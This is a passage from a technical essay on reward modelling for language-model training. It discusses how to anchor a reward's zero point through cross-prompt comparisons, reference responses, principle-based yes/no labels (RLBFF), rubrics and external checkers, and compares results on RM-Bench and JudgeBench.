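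The proof assumes that a gap of a given size is equally easy to see in both cases, which is doubtful when comparing a poem with a piece of code. The additional correct answers also come partly from knowing which prompts tend to get good responses. That knowledge doesn't help a developer choose between two responses to the same prompt.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless found a benefit from comparing responses across prompts. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either within or across prompts, and used each model to pick the best of many responses to a test prompt. Models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses across two datasets and six language models. The benefit was largest when the two responses available for each training prompt were of similar quality. It mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten, though cross-prompt comparisons were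 not clearly worse in that case.

The annotators in these experiments were existing reward models, which give every response a number and so can easily compare responses to different prompts. Their own offsets may also be arbitrary if they were trained on within-prompt comparisons. Choosing among responses to one prompt doesn't depend on the offset. The experiments therefore support cross-prompt comparisons as a source of training data, but they don't show that people can judge responses to different prompts on a common scale.

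A possible compromise is to compare responses only when their prompts are similar. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier method, RPO, that uses pairs from identical and similar questions and weights them by similarity. Answers to two questions about mortgages are easier to compare than an answer about mortgages and a poem. But responses on distant subjects would be linked only through long chains of comparisons, if at all.

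### A reference response for each prompt

A developer can also pick one response to each prompt and call its reward zero, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did in the work described earlier. The adjusted reward is

r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)

Subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt from the reward of response y cancels the per-prompt offset, so this method works with a reward model trained only on ordinary comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference is the log-odds that y beats the reference response, and a reward of zero means an even chance.

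A score of zero means the response is as good as the reference response, so the quality it represents changes with the prompt. Suppose the reference response has quality 6 on an easy prompt and 2 on a hard one. A response of quality 5 to the easy prompt gets −1, while one of quality 3 to the hard prompt gets +1. Developers therefore can't read a negative score as "unacceptable" or a positive one as "good enough". For training, a zero that changes this way may still be what they want, because the KL-optimal baseline is also higher on easy prompts.

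The zero point would be the same for every prompt if the reference response were equally good on all of them. A canned refusal is almost equally harmless on every prompt, but it is not equally helpful.

A single response sampled from a model also gives a noisy zero point. If the scores of responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, a zero set by one random response typically misses the prompt's average by about 1. Averaging twelve responses reduces this error to about 0.29. DRO addresses the same problem by learning a baseline for each prompt from other data.

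The choice of reference also determines how long the scale remains useful. Arena Hard is a chatbot benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that top models were scoring above 90% on the original version, which left little room to tell them apart. The second version has new prompts and a stronger reference, OpenAI's o3-mini, whose own score is 50% by definition. Scores on it are generally much lower and can't be compared with the old ones. If a training reward were anchored to a reference model, rewards from before and after a change of reference couldn't be compared either.

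### Narrower questions

People might agree more about the line between good and bad if they knew which quality to judge. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. About a third of the safety judgments still differed, even with 14 written categories of harm.

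RLBFF extends this idea to more than a thousand qualities. Each training example contains a prompt, a response and a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy of information, and the label records whether the response satisfies the principle. A reward model learns to answer yes or no, and its reward is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

Zero means that the model assigns both answers equal probability. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a Bradley–Terry score such as −14.5, which cannot be interpreted without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

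The labels come from written comments on about 40,000 pairs of responses. A language model listed the principles mentioned in each comment, quoted the supporting passage and recorded whether the response satisfied them. Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if the other annotators had raised a similar one, which reduced about 1.2 million extracted principles to roughly 100,000. The majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted principle and verdict in 88.9% of 126 checked examples.

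They also discarded the 13.8% of principles that responses satisfied only partially, because annotators could mean anything from 10% to 90% by "partially". This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes the cases that would show where the boundary between yes and no lies. If explanations labelled clear score 8 or more on a clarity scale and those labelled unclear score 3 or less, a dividing line at 4 fits the labels as well as one at 7. The reward model's zero still falls between the two groups, but its exact position depends on how the model generalises.

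The table compares reward models trained on the same kind of data. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a model can identify the better of two responses.

| Training labels | Principle used in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (Bradley–Terry) | none | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes or no on helpfulness | helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Yes or no on many principles | accuracy of information | 81.9% | 70.9% |
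| Yes or no on many principles | chosen to suit each part of the test | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The second row is the closest to a thumbs-up and does slightly better than comparisons. Training on many principles improves results further, but part of the gain comes from telling the model which quality matters in each part of the test. When the principle is always accuracy, the advantage on JudgeBench disappears. A slower version that reasons before answering reached 86.2% and 81.4% with suitable principles.

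None of these scores tests the zero, because adding the same offset to both responses' rewards wouldn't change which one wins. Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter chatbot on the reasoning model's rewards, which raised its Arena Hard score from 44.0% to 55.6%, against 47.5% with the Bradley–Terry model. But they used GRPO, which removes any absolute zero. RLBFF therefore seems to rank responses better, but it is still unknown whether its zero holds across prompts.

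How much a label depends on the labeller's threshold probably varies with the principle. Whether a response is in the language of the prompt is nearly a matter of fact. But its clarity depends on how much effort a reader is willing to make, so the labeller still has to choose a threshold, though only for clarity and not for the response as a whole.

Rubrics make the questions more concrete by listing what a good response to a particular prompt should contain. For a question about a painkiller, the items might be the maximum daily dose, the risk of combining it with alcohol and a warning for people with liver disease. Two readers will usually agree on whether a response mentions alcohol. The total is harder to interpret, because someone has to decide how many items are enough and whether omitting the dose is worse than omitting the alcohol risk. Two out of three may also mean a much weaker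 response on a prompt whose rubric has easier items, so the threshold depends on the choices of whoever wrote the rubric.

### A line outside the labeller

The boundary between good and bad is most stable when it depends on a criterion outside the labeller. A program that checks whether an answer equals 56 applies the same test regardless of how good the other answers are, how tired people are, or how many users click.

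Even this line can vary between prompts if the checker is imperfect. Wang and colleagues note that a checker may reject an answer of "3 hours" because the stored solution is "180 minutes". Suppose a model answers half the problems correctly in each of two sets, but the checker wrongly rejects a fifth of the correct answers in the set that involves units. The measured good rates are then 50% and 40%, and the log-odds reward for average performance is 0.41 lower on the second set, even though the model did equally well on both. This error can be found and corrected, unlike a user's strictness, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the checker.

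Good-or-bad labels are less firm in borderline cases than in arithmetic. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock, and one response is that the character would need a lockpick or should call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues label this response safe. Their cost model scores it 0.05 on a scale where 1 is unsafe, while Safe RLHF's model scores it 0.80. The safe label agrees with common sense, but the response is little use to a novelist.

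Now suppose the response accurately explains how to hold the lock under tension and lift its pins. Pandit and colleagues count any information that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Under that rule the response is unsafe, even though many readers would approve of it for a novel and the same explanation is easy to find in a library. A rule that considered the user's purpose and how much the response adds to public knowledge would probably allow it.

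Either rule would make labellers more consistent than asking them whether they like the response. The first is easier to apply because the labeller doesn't have to guess the user's intentions, but it still requires a judgment about what "could" assist a burglar. The choice between the rules also moves the zero for a whole class of prompts. Individual labellers then no longer set the zero, but it still reflects what the developer is willing to permit.

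A partly correct mathematical proof raises a similar problem. Suppose a model has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, but it proves this only for even n and forgets odd n. A formal proof checker, which verifies every logical step, would reject the proof, just as it would reject a blank page. A checker that checks only the conclusion would accept the proof, because the statement is true. A marker with a rubric might award two points out of three, one for splitting the problem into cases and one for proving one of them.

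The formal checker sets the right zero point if the developer needs a valid proof. A model that can't yet finish such proofs learns nothing when the checker rejects all of its attempts equally. The developer could reward the correct half without losing rigour by having the checker verify each case separately. But most proofs don't divide into equal halves, so someone would have to decide how much each part is worth and how many correct parts make an attempt good enough to encourage.
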